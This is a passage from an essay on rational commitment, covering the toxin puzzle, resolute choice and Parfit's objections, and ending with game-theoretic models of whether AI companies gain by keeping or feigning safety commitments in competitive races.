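Rudy-Hiller thinks that Mele's explanation is incomplete because it doesn't explain why an ordinary person is so sure that she won't try. He distinguishes a normative reason, which justifies an act, from a motivating reason, which explains what moved someone to do it. People often intend things that they cannot justify. A smoker who fully believes that he shouldn't buy cigarettes can still intend to buy them after work, because he knows what will move him to do so. In Rudy-Hiller's view, you cannot intend to drink the toxin, because you believe that nothing will move you to drink it on purpose.

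Some philosophers prefer a simpler explanation. They think the million is the wrong kind of reason, since only a reason for the act can be a reason for the intention. *Intentions, action, and reasons* (Semerani, 2025) lists a version of this view among the answers still under discussion. Rudy-Hiller objects that people do form intentions for the benefit of having them. For example, someone may choose now between two plans for next month simply so that she can stop thinking about it and do some work.

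Ted's motive for drinking, according to Rudy-Hiller, is that he intends to drink and has no reason to change his mind. Your intention could not supply its own motive in this way, because you would have a reason to change your mind. But Rudy-Hiller accepts that people sometimes act out of sheer wilfulness, doing a thing only because they decided to do it. This seems to imply, awkwardly for his account, that a sufficiently stubborn person who knew she was stubborn could win the million.

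That implication is plausible, and Kavka comes close to accepting it. He remarks that a promise to yourself might work if you were proud of never letting yourself off such promises, then stipulates that you are not like that. Mele's stricter rule also excludes people with this pride, because it gives them a reason to drink. But they are the people a partner most wants to find, because someone who already cares about keeping her word still has a motive to keep it after she has received the benefit. The puzzle is hardest for someone who wants to be sincere only because sincerity benefits her.

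### A scanner that makes mistakes

Real partners do not have Kavka's scanner. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaced it with a lie detector that sometimes errs. It correctly recognises a lie with probability P<sub>sen</sub> and a truthful statement with probability P<sub>spec</sub>. If the prize is worth M and drinking the toxin costs you T, a sincere person who says that she will drink, and then does, can expect

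P<sub>spec</sub> × M − T

A faker, who says the same but does not mean it, can expect

(1 − P<sub>sen</sub>) × M

Wapner's example sets M at $1,000,000 and T at $100,000, with a detector that catches 80 per cent of lies and accepts 90 per cent of true statements. The sincere person expects $800,000 and the faker $200,000. Setting the two formulas side by side, faking is the better bet when

T > (P<sub>sen</sub> + P<sub>spec</sub> − 1) × M

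With this detector, the toxin would have to be as bad as losing $700,000 before faking the intention became the better choice. Now suppose the billionaire dismisses his technician and relies on his own judgement. In Bond and DePaulo's review of lie detection, untrained people caught 47 per cent of lies and accepted 61 per cent of true statements.

| Who checks | Sincere person expects | Faker expects | Faking is better if the toxin costs more than |
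|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect scanner | $900,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Wapner's detector | $800,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Untrained person | $510,000 | $530,000 | $80,000 |

In the last case, faking pays $20,000 more than sincerity, even though the judge does slightly better than chance. A fine for anyone he takes for a liar would have to reach $250,000 to close that gap, because he also mistakes 39 per cent of honest people for liars.

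Sincerity is the better choice under the formulas when the check is reliable, but Kavka's argument still applies. A rational person who understands the offer knows that she will not drink, so she cannot get the $800,000 and can only lie and hope for the $200,000. As Wapner observes, someone who irrationally believed that drinking tomorrow could affect the scan tonight would have a much better chance of getting rich.

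His model also assumes that everyone who sincerely intends to drink does so. Suppose instead that some of them change their minds in the morning, without having planned to. With the untrained judge, a sincere person who drinks only 80 per cent of the time does as well as the faker, and one who drinks less often does better. The largest profit goes to people who sincerely intend at midnight to drink but are wrong about what they will do, like the self-deceived cooperators of the previous section. An experiment with a fallible detector might show whether real people could form the intention at all, but Wapner knew of nobody who had tried one.

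## McClennen's resolute choice: carrying out a plan after the benefit is received

Someone who has sincerely promised to return a favour still has to decide what to do once she has received the favour. By then she has gained everything the promise could bring her, and keeping it will only take up her time. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that she can still rationally keep her promise, because doing so is part of a plan she did well to adopt. He called this resolute choice.

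### Three ways of following a plan

In 1956 the economist R. H. Strotz began the formal study of such decisions with the story of Ulysses, who wants to sail home but expects to follow the Sirens once he hears them. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) distinguished three ways of dealing with this kind of problem, which he called myopic, sophisticated and resolute.

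Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, illustrates them with a dieter called Irene. Irene wants to go on a diet, but she knows that once it starts she will want to give it up. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut beforehand. These are the values she puts on each result when she plans the diet and later, when she is hungry:

| | When she plans | When she is hungry |
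|---|---|---|
| **She sticks to the diet** | 5 | 3 |
| **She has her jaw wired** | 4 | 1 |
| **She gives up the diet** | 1 | 5 |

She first chooses whether to see the dentist. If she doesn't, she chooses later between dieting and eating.

- A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will carry it out. Irene plans to diet, leaves her jaw alone and then gives up. By the standards she had when she planned, she ends up with 1.
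- A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and adopts only plans that she expects to carry out. Irene knows that without the wire she will eat, so she is really choosing between 4 and 1, and she goes to the dentist.
- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, although a fresh calculation would favour something else. Irene diets without the wire and gets 5.

Resolute Irene also does better than sophisticated Irene by the standards she has when she is hungry, since she gets 3 instead of 1. The chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* emphasises that she must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she carries it out. At the table she would still rather eat, but she can remind herself that she would be worse off if she had expected to give in, because she would then have had her jaw wired.

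Resolute people keep to a plan if events turn out as they expected, but may reconsider if they learn something new about the results. McClennen accepted that the case for resoluteness is weaker for people who doubt their own ability to choose rationally.

### Two farmers

Irene has to rely only on herself. In a version of Hume's example, Ruth's corn is ripe today and her neighbour Tom's will be ripe tomorrow. Tom decides today whether to help Ruth, and tomorrow she decides whether to help him. They will never deal with each other again, and each cares only about their own result.

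| | Ruth gets | Tom gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither helps** | 1 | 1 |
| **Tom helps, and Ruth helps in return** | 2 | 2 |
| **Tom helps, and Ruth stays at home** | 3 | 0 |

Suppose that both are sophisticated and know this about each other. They reason backwards from tomorrow. Once her own harvest is in, Ruth will stay at home, because that gives her 3 and helping Tom gives her 2. Tom foresees that helping her would leave him with 0, so he doesn't help. Ruth then has no reason to help him either, and each works alone and gets 1. A myopic Ruth might sincerely plan to return the favour, but a neighbour who knew her well would still refuse to help, because he would foresee that she would stay at home.

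If both are resolute and know it, Ruth adopts the plan of accepting help and returning it. Tom expects her to carry it out, so he helps, and they get 2 each. Only her resoluteness matters here, because Tom has nothing left to decide once he has helped. He doesn't need to be certain that she will turn up, because helping is worth more than 1 to him if he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that she will.

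A sophisticated Ruth could use a commitment device instead. She might leave a deposit with the miller, who will keep it if she stays at home. If losing it would leave her worse off by more than 1, she will turn up, and Tom can safely help her. But if the miller charges her 0.3, she ends up with 1.7 instead of 2. In McClennen's view, Ruth has only herself to blame for this loss. Tom would gladly cooperate if he could count on her, so she needs the deposit only to control what she herself will do tomorrow.

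### Separability

The sophisticated Ruth relies on two principles. The first, which McClennen accepted, is that she should judge her options by their results. He rejected the second, separability, which requires a person at any point in a plan to choose as she would if she faced the remaining options with no earlier plan or history.

Suppose a woman's harvest is already in and she has promised nobody anything. She can spend the day working in a neighbour's field or resting, and she rests. If separability is correct, Ruth should rest too. Ruth need not be short-sighted, since she may still consider every effect of her choice on the rest of her life. Separability only requires her to ignore how she came to face the choice.

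McClennen's argument against separability is pragmatic:

1. Decision theorists reject myopic choice because people who choose myopically do badly. A clever opponent can even lead them through a series of bets that is bound to leave them poorer.
2. Sophisticated choosers also do worse than they could. They work alone or pay for commitment devices, which use up resources, limit their freedom and may trap them if circumstances change.
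3. Only their own habit of judging each choice separately prevents them from getting the better result.
4. They therefore have the same kind of reason to give up sophisticated choice as myopic choosers have to give up myopic choice.

He concluded that weakness of will is a sign of imperfect rationality, and that advice about commitment devices is for people who are not fully rational. Andreou similarly concludes in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that if rational people can be resolute, paying to remove or penalise some of their options may be needlessly roundabout.

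McClennen found the other defences of separability weak. Some theorists appealed to intuition, but after forty years of debate many people had the opposite intuition. Others argued that only a person's present preferences can move her to act. He replied that she may now prefer to do what she decided earlier.

His comparison with myopic choice is not exact, though. When the myopic Irene leaves her jaw alone, she is wrong about what will happen next, which is a mistake even if separability is correct. The sophisticated Ruth predicts correctly at every point and takes the best option she has. She is worse off only because, given her character, she cannot make a promise that Tom would believe. That gives her a good reason today to want a different character, but McClennen's critics deny that it gives her a reason to turn up tomorrow.

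### How McClennen differs from Gauthier

Gauthier also thought that Ruth should help, but he described her state of mind differently. His constrained maximizer would still rather stay at home tomorrow, but helps anyway. In his 1988 paper on constrained maximization, McClennen denied that a rational person ever acts against her current preferences among the acts available to her.

For McClennen, Ruth's preferences depend on the plan she is following. The numbers 3 and 2 measure only how she ranks the two outcomes apart from any plan. When she is carrying out an exchange, she prefers to go to Tom's field. She then does what she most prefers, although it does not lead to the outcome she would rank highest on its own. McClennen therefore thought it might be misleading to call such a person a constrained maximizer.

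McClennen's account makes it easier to see what would get Ruth out of bed. But the account would be trivial if she just happened to enjoy sticking to plans, because the exchange would then be no sacrifice for her. McClennen wanted to show that she has a reason to form this preference, because she gains from being able to carry out plans. Psychologists had found that people's preferences often vary with how a choice is presented, which most theorists regarded as irrational. He suggested that preferences that vary with context are sometimes useful "and hence rational".

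By 1993 McClennen no longer considered his differences with Gauthier very significant, at least for his argument about following rules. Bratman has moved closer to the 1988 position. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007, revised 2025) reports that he now distances himself from the idea that resolute people rationally act against their current preferences. He suggests that when rationality favours sticking to a plan that conflicts with those preferences, there may be "rational pressure" to change them.

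MacIntosh also wants Ruth to change her aims. He argues that on Gauthier's theories, the reasoning that made Ruth cooperative leads her to change back once she has Tom's help. This reversion problem is Zenzinger's difficulty about lasting dispositions. MacIntosh's remedy, much like the one he favoured in 1989, is for Ruth to come to care more about keeping her promise than about the free day.

MacIntosh expects many philosophers to call this bad faith, though he argues that their view leads to contradictions. McClennen's account may face the reversion problem too, since he has to explain why her preference for following the plan would last after Tom has gone home.

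### Parfit's desert island

Parfit agreed that it can be rational to acquire a disposition, but argued that it may still be irrational to act on it. In his main example, two people live on a desert island and can read each other's characters perfectly. One of them has a bomb and keeps threatening to set it off to make the other his slave. She protects her freedom by becoming someone who ignores all threats, since he can see that threatening her is now pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She was right to acquire her disposition, but if she acts on it now, they will both die.

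Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for her to refuse. He later revised the principle behind this answer, and Parfit suggested a further revision:

- **A:** It is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed that it would make your life go better.
- **B:** It is rational to act on a disposition if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better.
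- **C:** It is rational to act on a disposition if you have reason to believe that having it is making your life go better now.

Gauthier moved from A to B, which allows her to hand over the coconut because she now knows that acquiring the disposition was a mistake. In Parfit's revised example, she would have died long ago if she had not learned to ignore threats, so the disposition has been good for her on the whole. A rescue party has also just landed, so she will soon be free if she gives in. Even so, B implies that she should refuse and die.

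C avoids this result, but it also releases Ruth from her promise:

| | First version of the island | The disposition once saved her life | Ruth, after Tom has helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Help Tom |
| **B** | Give up the coconut | Refuse and die | Help Tom |
| **C** | Give up the coconut | Give up the coconut | Stay at home |

Being trustworthy is in Ruth's interest while Tom is deciding whether to help, but not when her own turn comes. Gauthier needs a principle that binds Ruth and releases the islander in both versions. In *Assure and Threaten*, he proposed testing whether carrying out a commitment leaves you worse off than never having made it. That test seems to face the same difficulty as B.

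McClennen has a better answer to the first version of the island case, because a resolute person may reconsider when something unexpected happens. But suppose the islander knew from the start that her neighbour might lapse one day, and judged that only a disposition without exceptions would protect her. Then the lapse is not unexpected, and it is hard to see how she could be resolute and also give up the coconut.

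Parfit also denied that acts like Ruth's are needed for her policy to succeed. Tom helps because he can see today what she is disposed to do, and nothing she does tomorrow can affect that. Parfit called such acts "unwelcome side-effects" of a useful disposition. He compared them with the behaviour of a man who takes a drug that drives him briefly mad, so that a robber can't threaten him into opening his safe. Taking the drug is rational. But while he is mad, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit found it hard to believe that this is rational too, though Gauthier was willing to say that it is.

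Unlike this man, who never planned to burn his manuscripts, Ruth decided to work in Tom's field and knows why she did. So McClennen can reject the madman's bonfire and still defend Ruth. But he cannot claim that her turning up gets her the help.

### Whether a useful theory is a true one

Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier's original argument. Gauthier started from the standard theory of self-interest, on which an act is rational if the agent can expect it to be best for her. He argued that people would do better if they believed his theory, so self-interest gave them a reason to switch. Kagan's objection is that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two contradict each other. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it recommends.

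Gauthier later stopped using the standard theory as a premise. His main argument still seemed to be that people would benefit from accepting his theory. Parfit replied that the benefits of a belief are not evidence that it is true. Gauthier had imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposed that this demon rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. People would have a good reason to want to believe this, but it would still be false.

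Gauthier answered that acts differ from beliefs, because whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at it, while he saw no comparable standard for single acts. In his view, an act is rational if it results from a good way of deliberating. A way of deliberating is good if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, partly through the promises it lets her make. If he is right, usefulness makes a way of deliberating rational, rather than only giving us a motive to believe that it is.

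This reply deals with a demon who rewards beliefs, but a demon could also reward ways of deliberating. If a demon rewarded people for settling every question by tossing a coin, Gauthier would apparently have to call coin-tossing rational. Gauthier could accept this, but he would then be using "rational" in a sense that Parfit did not recognise.

Kagan's objection is less of a problem for McClennen, because he does not use one theory to support another that contradicts it. He and his opponents agree that results matter, and he argues that people who also accept separability get worse results. He can add that his opponents reject myopic choice for the same kind of reason. But they may answer that a principle can be correct even if accepting it leads to worse results.

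### Whether success is the right test

Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, questions the assumption that a way of choosing is rational if and only if it is successful by the agent's own standards. Where luck is involved, few people would accept this, since buying a lottery ticket can be foolish even if it wins. Verbeek argues that success is not a sufficient test even when the results are certain, if a person's preferences change over time. He describes three people whose preferences change in the same pattern as Irene's, and recommends a different way of choosing for each:

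- A woman who wants to keep her greatest possible regret small should be resolute, because the options she has already passed up still affect how much she may regret.
- A man who is curious about a highly addictive drug should be sophisticated and never try it, because he can't trust himself to stop.
- Mark, a boy who finds girls repulsive but expects to change his mind, could enrol in an all-male military school. He should be myopic and do nothing, because the change will be good for him.

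To decide each of these cases, Verbeek had to ask why the preferences changed and whether the person could carry out a resolute plan, because the pattern of preferences alone was not enough.

These examples show that resoluteness is not always advisable, which is consistent with McClennen's view. Verbeek notes that McClennen claimed it was superior only when a person's earlier and later selves can agree on which outcome is best. The examples also have little bearing on Ruth, whose preferences among outcomes never change. Her available options change, but she ranks 3 above 2 and 2 above 1 both today and tomorrow.

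Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, explains why this difference matters. Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by how well it serves the agent's preferences. Ruth can say on both days that being able to make a believable promise has served her preferences. But Irene's preferences change when she is hungry, and a way of deliberating that lets her eat then serves them best. A strict rule against exceptions doesn't help, because while hungry she would prefer a rule with a single exception, for today.

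Thoma also rejects the idea that the hungry Irene owes something to the Irene who made the plan. If they are like two different people, the later one never agreed to anything. If they are the same person, she has changed her mind, and people don't usually have to act on preferences they have given up. Thoma thinks a dieter may have a simpler reason to resist food, which is that her passing wish for it misrepresents what she has wanted all along.

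### When the benefit is already in hand

Gauthier's argument therefore fits promises better than temptations, yet philosophers agree more readily that people should resist temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so moving up always looks worthwhile, although the high settings are agony. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers widely agree that he should stop at some setting, but they don't widely agree that anyone should drink Kavka's toxin after receiving the reward.

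Bratman's no-regret condition explains the difference. The self-torturer will regret it if he keeps moving up, but Ruth will not regret staying at home, because she already has Tom's help. Thoma reports that, on what Bratman calls the standard view, an act's rationality depends on how well it serves the agent's preferences when she acts. People who reject this view seem to let what Thoma calls the "dead hand of the past" move them.

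McClennen can reply that Ruth will still have reason to carry out her plan tomorrow. She will still prefer exchanging help, which is worth 2 to her, to harvesting alone, which is worth 1, and she could not have arranged the exchange if Tom had expected her to stay at home. But by then Tom will already have helped her, and she will be choosing between returning his help, which gives her 2, and staying at home, which gives her 3. Both sides agree on these numbers but disagree about which comparison should guide her.

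Andreou suggests that the conflict between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating may disappear if we judge both over the same period. If we consider Ruth's whole course of action, exchanging help is her best option, and the best way of deliberating is the one that leads to it. If we consider only what happens from tomorrow morning, staying at home is best, and so is a way of deliberating that lets her reconsider. Parfit's claim that a rational disposition can lead to an irrational act depends on judging the disposition over the whole period but the act only from the moment of choice. However, a self-interested Ruth could still ask tomorrow why she should consider the whole.

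Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that people need resoluteness even to resist temptation. In their example, as described in the encyclopedia, someone surfs the web when she should be writing a memo. One more second of surfing never makes the difference, but she has to stop in time to finish the memo. She can stop at any suitable moment, whether or not she planned to. Ruth has less freedom, because Tom's corn will be ripe tomorrow and one decision settles whether she keeps her word.

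### Resolute liars

McClennen argued mainly about ideal conditions, in which everyone is rational and everyone knows this. He accepted that people who are unsure of one another have to be more cautious, but he didn't think secrecy by itself makes cheating rational. In Plato's story, Gyges has a ring that makes him invisible, and he uses it to kill the king and seize the throne. McClennen imagined that everyone had such a ring and that everyone would be worse off if they all used them. He argued that people who knew one another to be rational would then not use their rings. This argument depends on everyone being in the same position, but in Plato's story only Gyges has a ring.

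In his 1988 paper, McClennen acknowledged that a player would most like to be trusted and then defect. He set this possibility aside because he assumed that the other player could see what she was like. Without that assumption, a liar can be resolute too. If Tom will believe whatever Ruth says, her best plan is to promise, accept his help and stay at home. She will still think so tomorrow, and will need no willpower to carry it out. McClennen's reason for adopting a plan is that it has the best results of those the player can carry out, and for Ruth this plan does.

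Lying can be the better plan even if Tom is less gullible. If he believes a resolute Ruth with probability t, she can expect 1 + t. If he believes a lying Ruth with probability s, she can expect 1 + 2s, so lying is better whenever s is more than half of t. If Tom trusts 80 per cent of cooperators and 65 per cent of defectors, the rates used earlier to illustrate the pooled experiments, a resolute Ruth can expect 1.80 and a lying Ruth 2.30.

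Ruth might promise to help Tom but leave the decision until the morning, and then do whatever is best for her. She can expect to do as well as the liar if Tom trusts her equally often. McClennen's argument gives her no reason to turn up, since she never adopted a plan to help Tom.

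## Models of a developer that builds a safety reputation and may defect later

A self-interested Ruth can stay at home because she will never deal with Tom again. But a company deals with the same customers, employees and officials for years and may lose them all if it breaks a promise, so even a straightforward maximizer has a reason to behave well. An AI company with a reputation for safety may find it easier to hire people, sell to cautious customers and stay on good terms with governments. Does it gain from that reputation if it keeps the option to defect, for instance by releasing a model without the tests it promised?

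A developer can gain a lot by defecting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, explain why being first is valuable. Early users supply data that improve the model, and switching later is inconvenient for them. A company with better models in-house can also build the next one faster. This last advantage grows as models become more useful for research, so the temptation to cut corners may grow too.

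### The last-round problem

Two self-interested players are going to play the coin game exactly 100 times. As in McClennen's game of many rounds, both show tails in the last round. In round 99 they know this and can't change it, so they show tails then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they end up with $100 each when they could have had $200.

People in experiments often do better than this, at least for a time, possibly because they are unsure when the game will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

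An AI company's dealings have no scheduled last round, which should help sustain cooperation. But its managers may come to think that their next system will put them so far ahead that they no longer need anyone's goodwill. They would then have as little reason to protect their reputation as the farmer who is about to retire to Florida, and they would probably know this before anyone outside the company did.

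### A small chance of a committed partner

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that a little doubt about whether one player is selfish can prevent this unravelling. In their model, the second player thinks there is a small chance, δ, that the first player is committed to tit for tat, which means she cooperates in the first round and then always copies his previous move. If she is not committed, she is selfish. Her reputation is his estimate of the chance that she is committed.

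The coin game fits their model if we subtract $1 from every payoff. Mutual tails is then worth 0, mutual heads 1, exploiting the other player 2 and being exploited −4. With δ at 5 per cent and n rounds left, a selfish first player can reason as follows:

1. If she shows tails when a committed player would have shown heads, he will know that she is selfish. The last-round argument then applies, and both show tails until the end. She gets at most 2.
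2. If she goes on imitating a committed player, he still sees a 5 per cent chance that she is one. He could show heads until she lets him down and tails ever after. That would bring him n if she is committed and lose him at most 4 if she is not, so he can expect at least 0.05n − 4.
3. If she copies each of his moves, her total will be within 6 of his.
4. After allowing for the worst that could happen along the way, she can expect at least 0.05(n − 2) − 18 from imitation. This is more than 2 if more than 402 rounds are left.

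The selfish player therefore behaves exactly like a committed one for at least the first 598 rounds of a 1,000-round match, and at least the first 9,598 of a 10,000-round match. In general, whatever the length of the match, she imitates a committed player whenever more than 2 + (2a − 4b)/δ rounds are left, where a is the payoff for exploiting someone and b the payoff for being exploited.

Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose. If a is 1.5, b is −1 and the second player is certain that his partner is committed, defection should occur only in the last round, but their limit for the best equilibria allows it in the last 10. A limit of several hundred rounds is also little help in predicting what a company that releases a few important models a year will do. But the reasoning seems to describe real behaviour. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*,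 Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory and found that it predicted play well.

A long record of cooperation does not help the second player judge whether his partner is committed, because committed and uncommitted partners would have acted the same way. After 598 rounds of unbroken cooperation, he still puts the chance that she is committed at 5 per cent.

In another version of the model, he knows that she is selfish, but she is not sure that he knows. She keeps up the imitation in the hope of fooling him, and he pretends to be fooled because he gains from it too. Similarly, customers may privately doubt a company's motives and still treat it as trustworthy. A leaked memo could then end the arrangement by making everyone's doubts common knowledge, even if it contained nothing new to anyone.

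*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson 1982), a companion paper, likewise shows that a little uncertainty about payoffs gives players a reason to acquire a reputation early in a game, which can be for toughness as well as benevolence.

### Cashing in when the stakes are high

In the model of Kreps and colleagues, every round has the same stakes, so a selfish player waits until few rounds remain before defecting. In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Joel Sobel (1985; not the Howard Sobel who criticised Gauthier) asked when someone gains by using up a reputation. In his models, one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the other's reliability only from conduct. A friend becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An enemy benefits from doing the same until the stakes are high enough to justify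 losing his credibility.

Sobel's theory also explains how long arrangements can work without binding contracts. The trusting partner may receive years of good service, even from an enemy. But Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) observe that in models of this kind, a player typically builds trust first and then destroys it by exploiting it. In their model, a spy with a secret source ignores its information for a while so that his target thinks he is uninformed and acts more openly.

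### When defecting first pays

In an example that combines reputation with rising stakes, trust is worth 10 a period to an AI company. The company values each period at 0.9 of the one before, so future trust is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, for a total of 90. Outsiders discover a defection half the time, and if they do, nobody trusts the company again. The expected loss from defecting is therefore 45.

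The gain from defecting is 10 in the first period and grows by 20 per cent a period. It reaches 43.0 in period nine and 51.6 in period ten, so period ten is the first in which it exceeds the loss. Better detection postpones that moment, though not indefinitely:

| Chance that outsiders discover a defection | Expected loss | First period in which the gain is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 |
| 25% | 22.5 | 6 |
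| 50% | 45 | 10 |
| 100% | 90 | 14 |

Trust may also become more valuable as the company grows. If its value rises by 5 per cent a period and outsiders still discover half of all defections, the gain from defecting first exceeds the loss in period 18. If the value of trust grew as fast as the gain from defecting, the gain would never exceed the loss.

A company that considers only the current period's gain and loss defects in period ten. A feigning company that plans ahead may wait longer. If it means to defect only once, waiting one period multiplies the gain by 1.2 and discounts it by 0.9, which makes it worth 8 per cent more. The company therefore waits for as long as the stakes keep rising at this rate. Suppose they stop rising in period 15, when the gain is 128. In period ten, the plan to defect in period 15 is worth about 49 after subtracting the expected loss, compared with less than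 7 for defecting at once. The company that plans ahead therefore keeps a clean record for longer and defects when more is at stake.

On these figures, the option to defect is valuable, because a company that never defects can expect 100 in total, while one that waits until period 15 to defect can expect 119. A binding commitment would match that only if people paid about 11.9 a period, instead of 10, for being able to trust the company.

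Partners may well work out the same figures, and they will not pay for trust that they expect the company to betray. If they foresee that it will defect in period ten and again afterwards, they will stop paying from period ten on. The company then has nothing to lose by defecting in period nine, so it does. Partners can foresee that too, and trust unravels back to the first period, as in the repeated coin game. A self-interested company can therefore earn its 10 a period only while outsiders think it might be committed or are unsure how much it stands to gain.

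### How much a clean record proves

Outsiders may initially think a company is equally likely to be committed or feigning commitment. If a feigner always behaves well at low stakes, nine low-stakes periods of good behaviour do not change this estimate. If it instead has a 5 per cent chance of giving itself away in each period, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting through all nine, and a clean record raises the probability that the company is committed from 50 to 61 per cent.

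A single period with high stakes can reveal more. If a feigner would defect in such a period 80 per cent of the time, and outsiders would discover half of its defections, it would keep a clean record 60 per cent of the time. A company that keeps a clean record through that period is committed with a probability of 62.5 per cent, which makes the period slightly better evidence than nine quiet ones.

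Good conduct at low stakes is therefore weak evidence of how a developer will act when the stakes are highest. This is a problem for AI companies because, if their systems become steadily more valuable, the most important decision is always one that their record does not yet cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of the measures' long-term effectiveness is limited.

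In these reputation models, a betrayed partner can end the relationship. But a company's rivals have to keep competing with it whether or not they trust it, and their beliefs about its promises affect how fast they work. Models of AI races deal with this situation.

### Signing a safety pledge and breaking it

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two teams that lasts about 100 rounds. In each round the teams share a market benefit of 4 in proportion to their speeds. A safe team spends 1 a round on precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team spends nothing on precautions and moves at speed 1.5, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has earned. The winner takes a prize of 10,000, and teams that finish together share it.

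If the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, the average payoffs per round work out like this:

| | The other team is safe | The other team is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Your team is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Your team is unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

When the risk is between about 33 and about 78 per cent, the teams face a prisoner's dilemma, in which unsafe development spreads although they would do better if all of them were safe. At higher risks, safe development spreads by itself. At lower risks, the teams earn more by developing unsafely.

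Han and colleagues then let teams sign a pledge to be safe, which binds them only if both sign. They compared five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Safe signer | Yes | Safe if the other team signs, otherwise unsafe |
| Punishing signer | Yes | The same, but also punishes a fellow signer that is unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | Always safe |
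| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |

Both kinds of honest signer commit conditionally, since they are released if the other team refuses to sign. The cheat only feigns commitment. Punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and also slows the team that imposes it. In a simulated population of 100 teams, more successful strategies tended to spread because other teams copied them.

Teams that openly took risks came to dominate when the risk was low. Signers that used punishment dominated when it was moderate, and safe teams that hadn't signed dominated when it was high. Where safety was already advantageous, the pledge made little difference compared with punishing every unsafe team. It produced more safety at moderate risk if punishment was inefficient, and it left teams free to take small risks openly. The results were similar when an outside institution imposed the punishment,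 though a penalty half as large worked less well at moderate risk.

Some cheats survived when punishment was inefficient, probably because punishing slowed the punisher too much. A team that loses little speed by punishing slows from 1 to 0.7, which is still faster than the punished cheat. If punishing takes away a full unit of speed, the punisher stops and the cheat still wins. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation might be a better sanction.

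The model counts only the teams' own payoffs, so it leaves out the harm to everybody else when it treats unsafe development at a 30 per cent risk of disaster as desirable. It also assumes that a team always finds out when a fellow signer has been unsafe. This is less unrealistic than it sounds if cheats are unsafe in every round, because even poor inspectors would probably catch them before long.

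More seriously, none of the five strategies resembles Sobel's enemy. No team signs the pledge, works safely for 95 rounds and then cuts corners to win. Such a team would probably do well, because a punishment that slows it down has little effect when the race is nearly over. Its risk of disaster would also be low, because that risk rises with the number of rounds in which the winner ignored safety. The model therefore supports sanctions against teams that never meant to keep the pledge, but does not test them against teams that keep it until they are close to winning.

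### Promising to go slower

A company might also gain from a safety commitment because its rivals respond to it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to finish first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed.

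When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though each expects winning to leave it worse off than if nobody built the technology. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris (2026) account of the work that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race. Suppose a catastrophe would set every firm back by 100, while success without one would bring the winner 60 and the others nothing. If the risk of catastrophe is 40 per cent, winning has an expected value of −4, and watching a rival win has one of −40. Each firm would therefore prefer that nobody built the technology, but would rather win than let a rival win.

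A firm in this position can benefit from promising to go slower. If its rivals believe it will put more into safety, they have less reason to hurry and should slow down too, which makes the whole race safer. In the example, halving the risk would improve a loser's position from −40 to −20, so a firm could gain from a slower race even if it became less likely to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this may be why some firms call for regulation. An industry-wide rule reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a firm can want one for selfish reasons.

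The promise has this effect only if rivals believe it. A firm that quietly becomes more careful gets no response from them and may fall behind. It also matters that the commitment is binding, because a firm needs to commit itself only if going slower isn't already its best choice. Once its rivals have slowed down, it would therefore usually gain by speeding up again, at least a little, and it would gain most if they didn't notice. Sayre-McCord's objection applies here too, since a convincing pretence would slow rivals down just as well as a real commitment. The model shows what credibility is worth to a firm, but not how a firm that can change course would get it.

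This result does not depend on what firms can observe about one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) describes the Chicago model as an extension of an earlier static race, in which firms choose how much safety to sacrifice and never have to react to a rival's actions. Observation is central to Fudenberg and Koh's own model.

### How soon rivals notice

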